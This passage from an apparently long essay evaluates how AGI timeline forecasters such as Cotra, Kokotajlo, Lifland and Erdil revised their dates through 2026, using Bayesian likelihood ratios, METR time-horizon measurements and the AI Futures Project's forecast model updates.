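| Early 2025 | 1.5 to 3 | 2037 to 2046 | 2047 to 2074 |
| End of 2025 | 0.5 to 0.8, before 2030 only | 2039 to 2047 | 2049 to 2076 |
| End of 2026 | 3 to 8 | 2033 to 2042 | 2034 to 2059 |

Someone who started with Cotra's prior should therefore have moved their AGI forecast six to eleven years earlier by the end of 2022 and another three to seven years earlier by early 2025. They should then have moved it one or two years later during 2025 and five or six years earlier in 2026, for a net shift of 13 to 22 years earlier.

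The two priors start 27 years apart. If the forecasters take the highest ratio each time, they end one year apart, because strong evidence outweighs the difference in their priors. They are still 17 years apart if they take the lowest. A sceptic can therefore defend a date in the 2050s at the end of 2026, but only by giving every piece of evidence about the least weight that is plausible.

The ratios are judgments, and anyone who picks them now knows what happened in 2026. Hindsight could easily inflate the earlier ones.

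### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has published enough of its reasoning for readers to distinguish forecast changes caused by news from those caused by fixing mistakes. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) based the *AI 2027* scenario on the year they considered most likely for AGI, which was earlier than their medians. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the scenario in 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying, and readers might think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

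| Date | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Repairs to the model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028, across the team | same | METR's report on Anthropic |

AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The first two rows come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

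The new model of December 2025 predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. With Lifland's settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers much faster and in many copies. The AI Futures Project gives an approximate breakdown of this five-year shift.

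| Change to the model | Delay in years | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than predicted | 0.6 | New evidence |
| Other settings, mostly about time horizons | 0.4 | Revised judgment |
| AI helps research less before coding is fully automated | 2 | Repair |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 | Revised projection |
| Research needs computation for experiments as well as labour | 1 | Repair |

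The old *AI 2027* model ignored that research gets harder over time, and a bug made it overstate how much half-capable AI would help. Only about an eighth of the delay in the forecast clearly came from new measurements, and the team attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. So an outsider who heard that the team had moved its dates later should not have concluded that AI progress had slowed by nearly that much.

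Lifland set a good example by not trusting a single model, which protected his forecast against some of this. The old model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he expected unknown mistakes.

Kokotajlo's response to the new model is harder to defend. When it came out, he had private information that favoured shorter timelines, and he wrote that he expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter ones. He should have shortened his timelines immediately, unless he also saw a smaller chance of a larger update towards longer ones.

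Three months later he did shorten his timeline. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for an automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. These changes were mostly a response to new evidence. METR had revised its set of tasks, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.

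Part of Kokotajlo's change was more subjective. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, so he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that moves his forecast about six months earlier, perhaps a third of his total shift. He may have been right, but a vivid demonstration could have led him to make the same change even if it was unwarranted.

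In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, estimated a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. An AI company would prefer such a system to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development.

METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single cause. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on the doubled pace and METR's guess that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

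A result that surprising is a good reason to change a forecast, but also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose a speed-up of 1.7 really had a 4% chance beforehand, and METR had an 80% chance of reporting one if it was real and a 10% chance if the true speed-up was much smaller. The report would then raise the chance that the speed-up is real to only 25% (0.032 ÷ 0.128). The team had other evidence and never fully trusted its model, so 25% is probably too low. But METR would not have been surprised if the overall acceleration were 1.3 instead of 2, which would put AI's contribution at about 1.2.

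The team's simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and its full model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched METR's estimate. These methods share inputs, including METR's estimate and Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI helps them, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The model is also a weak basis for a precise date because it had just missed badly. Lifland and colleagues explored why but reached no strong conclusion.

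Other indicators were mixed. In February, the AI Futures Project had listed the indicators it would watch during 2026. If progress matched the scenario's speed, the leading company would reach annualized revenue of $55 billion, which Anthropic easily passed. The 80% time horizon would also reach about three working weeks by the end of the year, but in November METR measured only 27 hours for public models, even at 50% success. This revision was mostly a response to evidence, but it relied heavily on one uncertain estimate.

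### Why Ege Erdil kept longer timelines

In November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil compared forecasts in a written discussion called *AI Timelines*. Their median estimates for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away, respectively.

By April 2025, Erdil's median estimate for the automation of all remote work had fallen to about 20 years, with a 30% chance within ten. Erdil (2025) argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that people who expected AGI within a few years had no clear trend to extrapolate. No benchmark measured the ability to do every remote job, so he extrapolated revenue instead. He estimated that remote work was worth about $20 trillion a year worldwide, which the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially.

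Erdil expected growth to slow first, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, doubled at most twice in the next 25 years.

He also doubted that AI could speed up its own research enough to escape this limit. Researchers need computation and data as well as ideas, so millions of artificial researchers could be left waiting for experiments to run. He expected AI's advantage over people to shrink on harder work, too. Erdil estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks like online research. Automating all remote work might therefore take as much computing power as the brains it replaces, and building that much would take decades.

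These were good reasons in April 2025, and Erdil stated them clearly enough that evidence could count against them. The slowdown has not happened. He noted that Nvidia's annualized revenue had been growing by about $20 billion a quarter since early 2023. Over the year to November 2026, it grew by about $58 billion a quarter. Revenue is a better measure of investment than of useful work, but it was the trend Erdil chose.

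Erdil has changed his forecast accordingly. By November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040, according to Patel. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would accelerate tenfold over the next decade without much more computing power. He now gives 10% to 20% to a similar acceleration within three years, which is roughly three to seven times as likely per year. His main disagreement with Kokotajlo is still whether research can keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power, and METR's report doesn't settle that.

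The best-known forecaster with long timelines moved his forecast about 23 years earlier over three years. His 2040 date is within the range for both priors. His 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is slightly above the 17% chance of AGI by then that Cotra's prior gives even with the highest ratios.

### Who moved too little, too much or too late

AI researchers as a group appear to have shortened their timelines late. Their forecast date for HLMI moved by about the right amount over the whole period, but much of that change should have come by the 2022 survey, because language models had already improved a great deal.

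Metaculus users probably moved too far in 2023. Their median on the harder AGI question went from 2057 to October 2031. Starting from Cotra's similar median, a shift that large needs a ratio of about 55, but the highest defensible ratio for everything between mid-2020 and early 2025 is 9. Some of the shift is excusable because the question sets a lower bar than Cotra's, and GPT-4 was direct evidence about several of its tests. Results from 2026 have since brought defensible forecasts close to 2031, but Metaculus users could not have known those results in 2023.

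A well-calibrated forecaster would have shortened their timelines roughly as Lifland did. His median was 2060 in 2021, partly because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards short timelines. He moved it to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, and to 2031 by April 2025, though the evidence didn't require a median that early and one several years later would have been enough. Some of his reasons were weak. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland says he has forgotten why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

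Kokotajlo sharply shortened his timeline before most of the evidence existed. His forecast moved from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, though the first figure is a rough inference and the second was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. From then until January 2026 his median stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030, so he contributed almost nothing to the general shortening after 2022. For someone with a prior like his, the results of those years had only to justify keeping the forecast about the same.

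Greenblatt lengthened his timelines after GPT-5, which was sensible at the time but turned out to be too cautious. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, between the 135-day doubling time of early 2025 and the long-run 210 days, and to reach two working weeks around the start of 2028. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, they would reach that length in spring 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he also expected that by early 2027 models would succeed more often than not at a full day's research engineering. Public models already do better than that on METR's tasks, though not necessarily on real work inside a company.

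The shortest forecasts of late 2026 require either an unusual prior or very specific evidence. Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The AI Futures Project gives AGI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. Cotra's prior with the highest ratios gives it about 8% in 2027. To get from that prior to the project's range, a forecaster would have to think the evidence of 2026 was about 6 to 20 times as likely if AGI comes in 2027 as if it comes in the early 2030s. Someone who already had a median of 2028 or 2029 could get there with much weaker evidence, which is why Kokotajlo and Erdil can read the same METR report and still disagree about next year.
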